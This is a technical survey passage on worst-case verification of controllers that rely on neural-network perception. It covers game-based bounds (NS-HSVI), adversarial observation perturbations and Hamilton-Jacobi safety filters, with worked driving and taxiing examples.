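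Particles turn the integrals over a continuous belief into short sums. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that particle beliefs are more vulnerable to disturbances than beliefs spread over whole regions, and that a good approximation can take many particles. All the published runs start from one or two particles, so the machine's initial belief includes only one or two possible states.

### One linear program for each stage game

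To improve the lower bound at a belief, the algorithm solves the *stage game*, a single round in which both players act and the stored α-functions give the value of all later play. The opponent may randomize over its actions differently in every state. Because it knows the state, however, some single action in each state is worst for the machine, so the algorithm only has to compare the opponent's finitely many actions at each particle.

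This makes the stage game a *linear program*, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its main variables are the probability $p^{a_1}$ of each of the machine's actions and a guaranteed reward $v_i$ for each particle. The program maximises $\sum_i \kappa_i v_i$, subject to

$$v_i \le \sum_{a_1} p^{a_1} r(s_i,a_1,a_2) + \beta \sum_{a_1,\,s'} P(s' \mid s_i,a_1,a_2) \sum_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \lambda_\alpha^{a_1,o(s')}\, \alpha(s')$$

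for every particle and every action $a_2$ of the opponent. Here $o(s')$ is what the machine observes in the new state. The variables λ are nonnegative and add up to $p^{a_1}$ for each action and observation. They specify which mixture of α-functions the machine relies on after taking that action and making that observation.

The braking table has one particle and nothing follows the decision, so the program reduces to maximising $v$ subject to $v$ ≤ −200(1 − $p$) and $v$ ≤ −10$p$. The solution is again $p$ = 20/21, with a value of −9.52.

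The full programs are much larger, because λ has an entry for every combination of action, observation and α-function. In the pursuit game described below, the machine has eight actions and nine possible observations, so 515 stored α-functions give 37,080 entries. The algorithm solves one of these programs every time it visits a belief, and each visit adds an α-function, so the next program is larger.

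Yan and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi, which computes with rounded numbers and satisfies constraints only to within a small tolerance, but they do not discuss how this affects the bounds. If each update overstates the lower bound by at most δ, the discounted errors add up to at most δ/(1 − β), which is 3.3δ at β = 0.7 and 100δ at β = 0.99. With a tolerance of a millionth, the total error is negligible next to the gaps reported below, but a formally proven bound would require subtracting the error or checking the arithmetic exactly.

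### Updating a region at a time

The linear program computes the value only at the particles. The new α-function must also be defined at the infinitely many other states, and NS-HSVI computes its values there with a procedure called image-split-preimage-product.

As an example, the invented network above labels the region from 2 m to 4 m "unlikely". Suppose that the vehicle holds its speed and that the pedestrian moves 1.35 m towards the road or away from it in 0.3 seconds. Suppose also that the linear program has selected an α-function for each possible next label. The function for "unlikely" is worth −20 everywhere, and the function for "likely" is worth −100 below 1.85 m and −10 above.

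1. *Image.* The algorithm moves the whole region forward. Crossing takes it to 0.65–2.65 m, and going back takes it to 3.35–5.35 m.
2. *Split.* It cuts each image where the label or the α-function changes. The image under crossing has cuts at 1.85 m and 2 m, and the image under going back has one at 4 m.
3. *Preimage.* It moves the cuts back to the original region. The cuts from crossing land at 3.2 m and 3.35 m, and the cut from going back lands at 2.65 m.
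4. *Product.* It overlays all the cuts, including any at which the immediate reward changes. Within each resulting piece, all states lead to the same values, so the algorithm evaluates one state and assigns the result to the piece.

With β = 0.7 and no immediate reward, the new α-function is as follows.

| Piece | If the pedestrian crosses | If the pedestrian goes back | New value, 0.7 × the lower |
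|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2.65 m | −100 | −20 | −70 |
| 2.65–3.2 m | −100 | −10 | −70 |
| 3.2–3.35 m | −10 | −10 | −7 |
| 3.35–4 m | −20 | −10 | −14 |

One region has become four, and later updates can cut each of them again. The first two pieces have the same value, so the algorithm could merge them, and Yan and colleagues list merging adjacent polyhedra as a planned improvement. To save time, their update skips regions where the belief has no weight and assigns them the lowest possible total, L. The new function is therefore accurate near the belief it was computed for but often very loose elsewhere.

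### Closing the gap between two bounds

Repeating this update for all beliefs at once is ordinary value iteration. It converges to the worst-case value, but the number of α-functions grows exponentially with the number of rounds. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* applied value iteration to finite games and suggested updating only selected beliefs as the next step. Heuristic search value iteration does this, using the upper bound to guide the selection.

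The upper bound is stored as a list of beliefs, each with a number that the worst-case value there cannot exceed. Because the value is convex in the belief, a weighted average of these numbers gives an upper bound at the corresponding mixture of beliefs. In the cyclist game, the value is −20 when the vehicle is certain of L or of R, so it is at most −20 in between. Solving the stage game at the even belief adds a point with the value −60. The belief with probability 0.8 for L is a mixture of 60 percent certainty of L and 40 percent of the even belief, so its upper bound falls to 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−60) = −36. The lower bound was −40, so the true value is between −40 and −36. For a belief that is not a mixture of listed ones, the algorithm uses the nearest mixture and adds a penalty for the distance. The same quantity limits the loss from a wrong starting belief.

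The algorithm begins with the lowest possible total everywhere as the lower bound and the highest as the upper bound. It then runs trials from the starting belief. At each belief it solves the stage game once with each bound, improves both bounds there and moves on to a next belief. To choose that belief, it assumes that the machine plays as the upper bound suggests and the opponent as the lower bound suggests, so both are optimistic. Among the possible actions and observations, it follows the one with the largest probability-weighted *excess gap*:

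$$\text{excess}_t(b) = V_{ub}(b) - V_{lb}(b) - \rho(t), \qquad \rho(0)=\varepsilon, \qquad \rho(t+1) = \frac{\rho(t) - 2(U-L)\bar\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

Here ε is the accuracy wanted at the start, U and L are the highest and lowest possible totals, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. The tolerance ρ grows with depth because discounting shrinks the effect of later errors. When no excess remains, the trial ends and the algorithm improves the same beliefs again on its way back to the start.

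Discounting also limits how deep the search must go. With a reward of 100 per step and β = 0.7, the largest gap is 333. For ε = 1 and a negligible $\bar\varepsilon$, the tolerance exceeds that gap after 17 steps. At β = 0.99, the largest gap is 10,000, and the tolerance exceeds it after 917 steps.

Yan and colleagues give a proof that the search always stops with the bounds within ε of each other. They argue that two trials of the same depth cannot end at beliefs that are close together, and that only finitely many beliefs can be far apart because the set of all beliefs is compact. But under the distance they use, this set is not compact for a continuum of states, because any two beliefs that are certain of different positions are at the maximum distance, even if the positions are a millimetre apart. The conclusion still holds for the beliefs in their implementation, because a start with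 finitely many particles leads to only finitely many states within a limited number of steps, and the set of beliefs over finitely many states is compact.

The bounds are valid throughout, so a user can stop at any time. What remains uncertain is then the distance between the two numbers.

### Playing the policy one linear program at a time

The machine still needs a way to choose its actions using the computed bounds, and a table with an action for every possible history would be enormous. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) computes each action when the machine needs it. The method adapts *continual resolving*, a technique from the poker program DeepStack, which solves the rest of the game afresh at every turn and uses trained networks to estimate the opponent's prospects. Horák and colleagues had already replaced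 those estimates with precomputed lower bounds in finite games, and Yan and colleagues do the same for continuous states.

While playing, the machine stores its belief and one α-function, $\alpha_1$, which holds the minimum expected reward it has to preserve for each state. At every step it does the following:

1. It solves the stage-game program with the extra constraint $v_i \ge \alpha_1(s_i)$ for every particle.
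2. It draws an action from the resulting probabilities.
3. It observes its new local state and percept, and updates the belief as if the opponent had chosen among all actions with equal probability.
4. It replaces $\alpha_1$ by the mixture of α-functions that the program selected for this action and observation.

The cyclist game shows why the extra constraint matters. If the belief in L is 0.6, slowing down and dodging for L both have an expected reward of −60, so the ordinary program can choose either. But suppose the machine's earlier choices relied on getting at least −60 in both positions. The constraint then rules out dodging for L, which gives −120 if the cyclist is at R. A cyclist who does not randomise as the belief update assumed may be at R much more often than 40 percent of the time.

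The proof that this policy achieves the lower bound goes by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the machine follows the procedure for $t$ steps and then plays at random. For every state $s$ to which the belief gives positive probability, and for every policy of the opponent, the claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}_s[Y] \ge \alpha_1(s) - \beta^t (U-L).$$

The claim holds for $t = 0$ because no total is below $L$ and no α-function exceeds $U$. For the step from $t$ to $t + 1$, the linear program's ordinary constraint ensures that, for each of the opponent's actions, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next α-function is at least $v_i$. The extra constraint ensures that $v_i$ is at least $\alpha_1(s_i)$. The error from the next state is multiplied by β, which gives the claim for $t + 1$. The error goes to zero as $t$ grows, so averaging over the starting belief gives an expected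 reward of at least $V_{lb}$, whatever the opponent does.

This proof uses the belief's weights only at the start. Later they affect what the program maximises but not its constraints, so the guarantee holds even if the weights are badly wrong. It fails only if the true state is missing from the list of particles. To prevent this during play, Yan and colleagues assume that the opponent may take any action, because the update in the finite method could otherwise drop the true state from the list. This assumption does not help if the game begins at a state that is not among the initial particles, even if the nearest particle is only a few centimetres away.

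The policy achieves the computed lower bound even if the search runs out of time, but it may then fall well short of the worst-case value. Running the policy takes more computation when the belief contains more particles, because the linear program grows in proportion to their number. Accounting for every possible action of the opponent can produce a great many particles. Yan and colleagues identify this as a problem and propose that future work assume an opponent whose actions are less evenly distributed, which would put the safeguard at risk.

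The upper bound also yields a matching policy for the opponent. At each step, the opponent simulates the belief the machine should hold and solves one linear program. From the starting belief, this policy keeps the machine's payoff at or below the upper bound, but it does not fully exploit the machine's mistakes during play.

### The pursuit and crossing experiments

In the pursuit game, a pursuer and an evader move inside a three-by-three square divided into nine cells. The evader can move in four directions and sees everything. The pursuer can also move diagonally, but it observes only its own cell, as labelled by a network with one hidden layer of 14 neurons. The pursuer earns 100 for a capture, which occurs whenever both are in the same true cell, and the game then continues. Yan and colleagues trained a regular network, whose preimages consist of 48 polytopes (bounded polyhedra), and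 a coarser one with 50. They limited one run to 15 minutes and stopped all the others after two hours.

| Game | β | Starting points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 1 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 1 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 2 | 4.53 | 11.57 | 120 |
| One pursuer | 0.8 | 1 | 9.88 | 16.29 | 120 |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 1 | 22.39 | 58.91 | 120 |
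| One pursuer, coarser network | 0.99 | 1 | 34.97 | 35.97 | 3 |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 1 | 14.13 | 39.94 | 120 |
| Pedestrian and vehicle | 0.7 | 1 | 620.54 | 666.67 | 120 |
| Pedestrian and vehicle | 0.7 | 2 | 526.34 | 666.67 | 120 |
| Pedestrian and vehicle | 0.8 | 1 | 805.92 | 1000.00 | 120 |

The first two rows show the search slowing down. It completed 169 iterations in the first 15 minutes and only 95 more in the next 105 minutes, while the number of α-functions rose from 184 to 515. Most of the late progress was in the upper bound, which fell by 2.55 while the lower bound rose by 0.21. The 2024 paper reports a separate two-hour run at the same discount, with bounds of 5.07 and 6.07. If both runs started from the same belief, combining their bounds puts the true value between 5.28 and 6.07.

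A higher discount factor makes the problem harder because later rewards count for more. The gap between the bounds is 1.35 at β = 0.7 and 36.5 at β = 0.9. With two pursuers, the number of joint actions doubles from 32 to 64 and the final gap is almost 26. The lower bound for two pursuers is still more than twice the upper bound for one, so the second pursuer helps if the starting positions are comparable.

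We can identify the coarser network's row because Yan and colleagues write that its run was the only one to converge before the timeout. It is also the only row at β = 0.99, so the table does not compare the two networks at the same discount. The evidence that the coarser network hurts the pursuer comes from simulations. In one, the pursuer stands in the centre cell, but its network labels its position as a corner, and the next label is also wrong. The evader moves to a corner that the pursuer will not visit and stays there.

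These errors harm the pursuer by restricting its moves, not by withholding information. With a single starting point, the pursuer knows where it begins, and its moves are deterministic, so it can calculate its position at every later step and predict every label. But the game determines the pursuer's available moves from the perceived cell, so a pursuer that the network places in the lower left corner cannot move left or down, wherever it really is. The experiment therefore measures the harm from letting a wrong label restrict the controller, and provides little evidence about the harm from uncertainty, which the cyclist example isolates.

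The continuous state space also matters less here than one would expect from the model. Every move along an axis is one unit long, and the square is three units wide. From a starting point off the cell boundaries, each player can occupy only nine points, so the game has at most 81 pairs of positions, and the finite method could list them all. The continuous method has the advantage that its α-functions also apply to other starting points in the same regions, but the published runs do not test this.

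The crossing is a better test of perception because the labels there carry information about what the pedestrian did. The rewards at the crossing are −200 or 0, yet the reported bounds are positive. For β = 0.7 they start at 0 and 666.67, which is what one would get by adding 200 to the reward at every step. Removing this shift puts the worst-case value between −46 and 0 in the first crossing row, between −140 and 0 in the second, and between −194 and 0 in the third. The upper bounds never moved from their initial values. Yan and colleagues explain that they chose starting beliefs from which an optimal vehicle should be able to avoid a crash. The lower bound would then have had to rise to 0 to meet the upper bound, but it had not done so after two hours and about 300 iterations.

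### What limits the size of the problem

Better preimage software would remove only part of the running time. The coarser network had slightly more polytopes than the regular one, yet its run finished in three minutes with five α-functions because fewer regions were reachable in the game. Yan and colleagues attribute the long running times to the number and size of the linear programs, the operations on polyhedra and the branching caused by randomised policies. The finite method is also slow, and Horák and colleagues allowed it ten hours per run.

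Work on one-sided games still builds on the same family of algorithms. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines these games over finite sets of states, actions and observations, and describes existing solvers as adaptations of exact and point-based value iteration for POMDPs. Preimage approximation can now handle convolutional networks that process images. The network in the pursuit game has only 14 hidden neurons and takes two coordinates as input. Even so, the best two-hour run at β = 0.7 left the bounds about 1 apart, at 5.07 and 6.07.

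## View two: let the adversary choose what the perception module reports

In Yan and colleagues' game, the opponent can exploit the network's mistakes only by moving the pedestrian. Supporters of a second view object that this leaves out tampering with the camera or its images, as well as glare, dirt and other conditions absent from the network's training data. They place the adversary in the perception channel, between the world and the controller.

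In the cyclist example, a network that separates L from R lowers the worst-case cost from 60 to 20. If the adversary can also choose the percept freely, it can report "L" in both positions. The network then gives no benefit and the cost returns to 60, even though this adversary knows no more than the cyclist did.

### A perturbation set around each state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this adversary a precise limit. Their *state-adversarial Markov decision process* adds a *perturbation set* $B(s)$ to each state $s$ of an ordinary decision process. At the crossing, for example, $B(s)$ could contain every pedestrian position within half a metre of the true one. One step runs like this:

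1. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and picks a report $\tilde s$ from $B(s)$.
2. The machine receives $\tilde s$ and picks an action.
3. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and on the true $s$.

The adversary cannot change the world itself, so a pedestrian in this model steps out only by chance. To guard against an opponent who can change both the world and the reports, a modeller has to include both kinds of action, as in the cyclist calculation above. The machine's belief is also less precise than in view one, where a percept rules out every state that the network would have labelled differently. Here, a report rules out only the states whose perturbation sets do not contain it.

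Suppose first that the machine's policy π is fixed and uses only the latest report. The adversary then faces an ordinary decision problem with nothing hidden from it, in which its actions are the reports in $B(s)$. The machine's worst expected reward from each state satisfies

$$\underline V(s) = \min_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a) + \beta\, \underline V(s')\big].$$

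Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the only solution, as with the minimax operator of view one. For a small problem, this gives the exact damage from the best attack on that policy.

For larger problems, one can bound the damage by comparing an attacked run with an unattacked one. Let κ be the most that a permitted report can change the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any group of actions. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the same measure. With matched random draws, the two runs visit the same states until their actions first differ, which happens with probability at most κ at each step. If the actions first differ at step $t$, the loss is at most $\beta^t(U-L)$, where $U$ and $L$ are again the highest and lowest possible totals. The overall loss is therefore at most κ($U-L$)/(1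 − β). At the crossing with β = 0.7, a κ of 1 percent limits the loss to about 22. A defence can reduce κ by training the policy to act almost identically on neighbouring reports, but a policy that treats them too similarly will ignore real differences between them.

### When no policy is best from every state

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues proved that some of these processes have no policy that is best from every starting state, among policies that use only the latest report. In their three-state example, the policy that earns 100 without an attack earns 0 under the worst attack, while choosing actions at random earns 50.

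The cyclist example shows why, if we assume that the cyclist always swerves into the vehicle's path and the adversary chooses only the percept. The best policy from L is to dodge for L, and the best policy from R is to dodge for R, each with a loss of 20. If the adversary reports "L" in both positions, the vehicle gets the same input and must act with the same probabilities in both. Dodging for L then gives a loss of 120 at R, and slowing down gives a loss of 60 in both positions, so no policy achieves a loss of 20 from both.

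This left open whether a policy that remembers past reports could be best from every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that no such policy exists in the three-state example. They also proved that a best policy exists once the starting distribution is fixed, provided that the sets of states, actions and reports are finite. For the cyclist with even odds of L and R, that policy is to slow down. This makes the negative result less damaging than it sounds, because view one also defines the worst-case value for a given starting belief and does not promise a policy that is best from every state.

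The same paper turns the state-adversarial process into a one-sided game by splitting every step into two half-steps. The adversary picks the report in the first and the machine acts in the second, while the other player has only a dummy action. The discount factor becomes √β because there are twice as many steps, and dividing the rewards by √β leaves the totals unchanged. Kaplowitz and colleagues can then use the finite algorithm of Horák and colleagues, on which NS-HSVI is also based. The first two views can therefore share a solver, and they differ in the actions available to the opponent.

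Memory can help either side. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the machine's value is 0.25 if neither player has memory and 0 if both do, because the adversary can then base its misreports on the machine's first action. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the value is 0.857 without an adversary. The attack lowers it by 0.040, to 0.817, when both players have memory, and by 0.098, to about 0.759, when neither does. Memory helps the machine more in this game because it makes manipulation easier to detect.

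With Freeway's default settings, an agent could play optimally without looking at the screen, so false reports could not affect its play. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore searched for two starting screens that the adversary could pass off as each other. They allowed the adversary a Euclidean distance of 500, or about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly, and found two screens 487 apart. The game lasted 12 decisions, and the solver needed only two seconds because many of the game's states behave alike. On random game trees with four actions per step, solving time rose by a factor of roughly 20 to 40 for every two extra steps. Ten steps took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory.

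### A network that is always right and one that is always wrong

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) avoids having to specify a perturbation set by simulating the system twice, once with an imaginary network that classifies every image correctly and once with an imaginary network that misclassifies every image.

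The main example is an emergency braking system in a car that approaches a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. Radar measures the distance within 30 m. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and an image classifier to detect that something is ahead. Some combinations of speed and distance end in a crash even with perfect classification, so improving the network can't prevent it. Others end safely even if every image is misclassified. The *region of uncertainty* contains the combinations that are safe with perfect classification but unsafe if every image is misclassified. The classifier's output can affect whether the car crashes only in this region.

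Dreossi and colleagues then looked for real mistakes inside that region. They generated road pictures that varied in the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, and found pictures in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, missed the car. They put some of these back into the simulation:

| Speed | Distance | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | crash |
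| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | no crash |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | no crash |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | no crash |

At 27 mph and 45 m, moving the car sideways in the picture until AlexNet recognised it raised the score from −23.86 to 9.09. Since the speed and distance did not change, this pair of runs links the crash to the misclassification. Inception-v3, a stronger classifier, also got a picture wrong at a distance of 4.88 m, but the mistake had no effect because the system uses radar at such distances.

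The method searches for failures, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none. Dreossi and colleagues write that one cannot expect a proof for the complicated simulators they use. They suggest that the same two-network scheme could support proofs if a verifier replaced the simulations and covered the whole region of uncertainty.

Such a proof would need a further condition, because a network that is always wrong is not always the most dangerous one. Suppose a car passes an obstacle on the left when the label is "cone" and on the right when it is "barrel", and both sides are free. The car gets past whether the label is always correct or always wrong. If the label keeps changing, the car may steer back and forth until it hits the obstacle, even though this starting position is outside the region of uncertainty. The scheme is safer for emergency braking, where failing to detect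 a car can usually only delay the brakes. With three or more labels, as at the crossing, the modeller also has to decide which wrong label the second network outputs.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the system safe

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) account for changing labels by considering every possible sequence of outputs. They start with a network whose estimates can be "arbitrarily wrong" and calculate which sequences the rest of the system can tolerate.

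The example is an aeroplane that follows the centre line of a taxiway using a camera and TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates the plane's position and heading. The plane must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The coarsest model has three strips of taxiway and three headings, and the controller responds to the network's estimate as follows.

| Estimated position | Heading left | Straight ahead | Heading right |
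|---|---|---|---|
| **Left strip** | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| **Centre strip** | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| **Right strip** | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The plane starts in the centre strip, pointing straight ahead. If the network outputs "centre strip, heading left", the controller turns right, which takes the plane into the right strip, heading right. From there, going straight or turning right again violates one of the two limits, so the plane stays within them only if the next output is one of the three that produce a left turn. One of those three is the correct estimate, and the other two are wrong but harmless.

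The *weakest assumption* collects all such restrictions. If $M$ is the controller together with the plane, and $P$ is the safety property, the weakest assumption $A$ is the one for which, with every possible perception component $N$,

$$M \parallel N \text{ satisfies } P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \text{ satisfies } A,$$

where ∥ means that the two components run together. A stricter requirement would reject some networks that are safe, and a looser one would admit some that are not. To compute $A$, the algorithm marks the failure states, works backwards to every state from which the right output can no longer prevent failure, and forbids the outputs that lead there.

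During operation the controller does not know the true state, so it cannot check an assumption about that state. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second version that refers only to the network's outputs. This version has to forbid any output sequence that might lead to failure, and for some systems it forbids every sequence. For the taxiing plane it is small, with 7 states in the coarsest model, which has three strips, compared with 99 for the controller and plane together. With 101 strips, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and plane, and takes 82 seconds to compute.

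The assumption is small partly because of the model. The plane starts from a known position and every command has exactly one result, so the monitor can compute the true position from the outputs and the commands they trigger. A controller that kept the same record could steer without the camera. With wind or a slippery surface, several true positions would fit the same record, and the assumption would have to forbid more outputs.

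Păsăreanu and colleagues say that proving TaxiNet satisfies the assumption is infeasible because nobody can precisely model the camera and all lighting conditions. They propose using the assumption as a run-time monitor that aborts the run as soon as the outputs violate it. In the model, the abort ends the run, so the guarantee does not cover bringing a moving aeroplane to a safe stop.

The monitor may also abort often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated TaxiNet's error rates from 11,108 images and found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The rates in their appendix imply that the controller turns right at the first step with probability 0.29 and that the monitor then aborts at the second with probability 0.26. Including the mirror case, the chance of an abort within two steps is about 8 percent. These rates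 depend on the images used to estimate them, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates them separately for each environmental condition.

### How much the adversary may change

Critics of this view reply that an adversary with no limits makes almost every system unsafe. When reports carry no information, the machine can be safe only if it would be safe with its camera covered. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that an unbounded adversary makes the problem "trivial". In the crossing game, braking and never moving again is a blind policy that is safe from some starting points, but only because the game's rewards include nothing for making progress.

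The worst-case cost therefore depends on the size of the perturbation set, and can change abruptly with it. Suppose L and R are 2 m apart and a sensor reports the cyclist's sideways position. An adversary that can shift the report by less than 1 m cannot make the two positions look alike, so the worst-case cost is 20. If it can shift the report by exactly 1 m, it can report the midpoint for both, and the cost rises to 60. Two analysts who set the limit at 0.9 m and 1.1 m will reach opposite conclusions about the same sensor. Under the weakest assumption, the analyst avoids choosing a limit by working out how much error the system can tolerate, but someone still has to find out whether the network's error stays within that tolerance.

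Most research on this adversary sets the limit by convention. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which proposes a training method, follows earlier work in letting each number in the observation change by at most ε at every step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead applies one limit to the whole sequence of changes. Under a total Euclidean limit of ε, an adversary that spreads its changes evenly over 100 steps can alter each report by only ε/10. If it could alter each report by the full ε, its total would be 10ε.

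The 2026 work certifies policies that act on deliberately noisy readings. Random noise with standard deviation σ in every reading masks small alterations. For alterations fixed in advance with total Euclidean size at most ε, an outcome that has probability $q$ under the noise alone keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a vehicle avoids a crash in 95 percent of noisy runs, it still avoids one in at least 87 percent when ε is half of σ, and in at least 74 percent when they are equal. When ε is twice σ, the guarantee falls to 36 percent. Increasing σ improves these figures for a given ε but also makes the readings worse when nobody is attacking.

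*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) questions whether an adversary held to limits of this kind is dangerous. It notes that defences based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, can already mitigate such attacks even when ε is large. A policy that does well against these attacks may still fail against other kinds of change.

Part of the problem is that the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Brightening a grey image of 1,000 by 600 pixels by 20 levels moves it a Euclidean distance of about 15,500, and the pedestrian stays visible. If a distant pedestrian covers 10 by 30 pixels and differs from the background by 60 levels, an image without the pedestrian is only about 1,040 away. A limit that allows the brightening also lets the adversary remove the pedestrian, and no controller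 can detect the removal from that image. Limits in metres or labels, as in the cyclist and taxiway examples, are easier to interpret, but they apply to the network's output, so using them requires evidence of how far that output strays from the truth in real conditions.

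## View three: prove safety as a property of its own

The first two views differ on what the opponent controls, but both score the machine by a discounted sum of rewards, so a crash is one penalty among others. Supporters of a third view object to this score and first prove that a specified bad event cannot happen. They then let the machine collect as much reward as it can using only the actions the proof allows.

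Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, argue for treating safety separately when a machine learns by trial and error. If safety and performance both enter the reward, the machine can trade one for the other at a rate set by the designer's weights. Restricting it to safe actions prevents this trade. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, add that methods based on discounted rewards can push the probability of a bad event close to zero only with a discount factor close to 1, which makes them far slower.

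There is also an engineering argument. Weekly and Bayen (2026) point out in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that nobody can certify a large learned planner by inspecting it, so they propose putting a small component behind it that is proved to keep the system safe. This *safety filter* lets a proposed action through if the system stays in a safe set, and otherwise replaces it. Because the proof covers any action the planner proposes, engineers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof.

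### Keeping the worst margin

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes a safe set, the states from which the controller can always avoid harm, by working backwards from the unsafe states. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe the calculation in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* as a game in which one player steers the system away from the unsafe states and the other steers it towards them. The second player stands for wind, modelling error or another vehicle. The states from which the second player can force a failure form the *backward reachable tube*, and all other states are safe.

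This game has only two outcomes, which makes it awkward to solve numerically. Bansal and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question with a margin $c(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest unsafe state, which is negative once the system has failed. The value of the game is the worst margin over the whole run. With $T$ steps in total, the calculation starts from $V_T(x) = c(x)$ and goes backwards:

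$$V_k(x) = \min\Big(c(x),\; \max_u \min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big),$$

where $u$ is the control, $d$ the disturbance and $f(x,u,d)$ the next state. The minimax operator of view one adds the present reward to the discounted future. Here the outer minimum keeps whichever is worse, the present margin or the future one. A good stretch later cannot make up for a failure, and a late failure counts as much as an early one.

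Suppose one car follows another and must stay at least 5 m behind it. Let $x$ be the gap beyond those 5 m and $w$ the speed at which the gap closes, in m/s. In each one-second step, the rear car can hold its speed or brake at 3 m/s², and the front car can hold its speed or brake at 1 m/s². The rear car's best action is to brake, and the worst case is then that the front car brakes too. If both brake, the gap shrinks by $w - 1$ metres and the closing speed falls by 2 m/s.

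1. At the end, the margin is the gap: $V_2(x,w) = x$.
2. With one step left, $V_1(x,w) = \min(x,\; x - w + 1)$.
3. With two steps left and a closing speed of 2 m/s, both cars brake and reach a gap of $x - 1$ with a closing speed of 0. From there $V_1 = x - 1$, so $V_0(x,2) = \min(x,\; x - 1) = x - 1$.

If $x$ starts at 0.8 m, the margins are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8 m. Their sum is positive, but the car has come too close, and the recursion returns −0.2. At this closing speed, the safe set begins at $x$ = 1 m. Looking further ahead cannot raise the value. Here the value stays the same because the gap grows again after the first second.

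The filter needs only this value function. Suppose $x$ is 3 m, the gap is closing at 1 m/s, and the planner proposes holding its speed. In the worst case the front car brakes, which leaves a gap of 1.5 m closing at 2 m/s. The value of that state is 0.5, so the filter allows the action. If $x$ is only 2 m, the same action can lead to a value of −0.5, so the filter brakes instead.

Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance respond to the control chosen at the same instant, an advantage that the pedestrian in view one does not have. This advantage does not affect a guarantee without exceptions, because an action then counts as safe only if it is safe against every disturbance, whether or not the disturbance is chosen second.

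### GUARDIAN: a filter for every state the image allows

The standard filter needs the true state, while a machine that sees through a network has only an estimate. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, accept the adversary of view two, who alters the camera image within a limit, and build a filter that tolerates the resulting uncertainty. At each step it does the following:

1. It receives an image $\tilde y$ and assumes that an attacker has changed each number in it by at most ε. The true image therefore lies in a known box around $\tilde y$.
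2. Network verification software computes linear bounds on the network's output over the whole box, much as PREMAP2 does for preimages. This gives a lowest and a highest estimate for each state variable.
3. The filter widens this range on both sides by $e$, the largest error that the network is assumed to make on an image nobody has altered. The result, $\bar{\mathcal X}$, contains the true state.
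4. It evaluates the planner's action $u$ at the worst state in the set and under the worst disturbance: $\Phi(\bar{\mathcal X},u) = \min_{s \in \bar{\mathcal X},\, d} V(f(s,u,d))$.
5. If $\Phi$ is at least 0, the action goes through. Otherwise the filter applies the action with the highest $\Phi$.

In the car-following example, suppose the network estimates that the gap $x$ is 3 m, with a known closing speed of 1 m/s. An attack could have shifted the estimate by up to 0.4 m, and the network can be off by up to 0.3 m even without an attack, so the true $x$ lies between 2.3 and 3.7 m. Holding speed from 2.3 m can lead to a gap of 0.8 m closing at 2 m/s, where the value is −0.2, so the filter brakes. If the gap were known to be exactly 3 m, the filter would have let the car hold its speed.

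If even the best action leaves $\Phi$ below zero, the set may contain a state that no action can keep safe. Rober and colleagues prove that the true state can still stay safe. Their theorem covers systems with a single control input that enters the dynamics linearly. If the system starts in the largest safe set $\Omega^*$ and two assumptions hold, the filter keeps it in $\Omega^*$ at every step.

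The first assumption is that the value function is smooth near the boundary of $\Omega^*$ and that, for any convex group of states there, one direction of control is good for all of them. In symbols, $\nabla V(f(s,u,d))^\top g(s)\,u \ge 0$ for every state $s$ in the group, every disturbance $d$ and every available control $u$ in that direction, where $g(s)$ is the effect of the control on the state. Engineers can check this before deployment.

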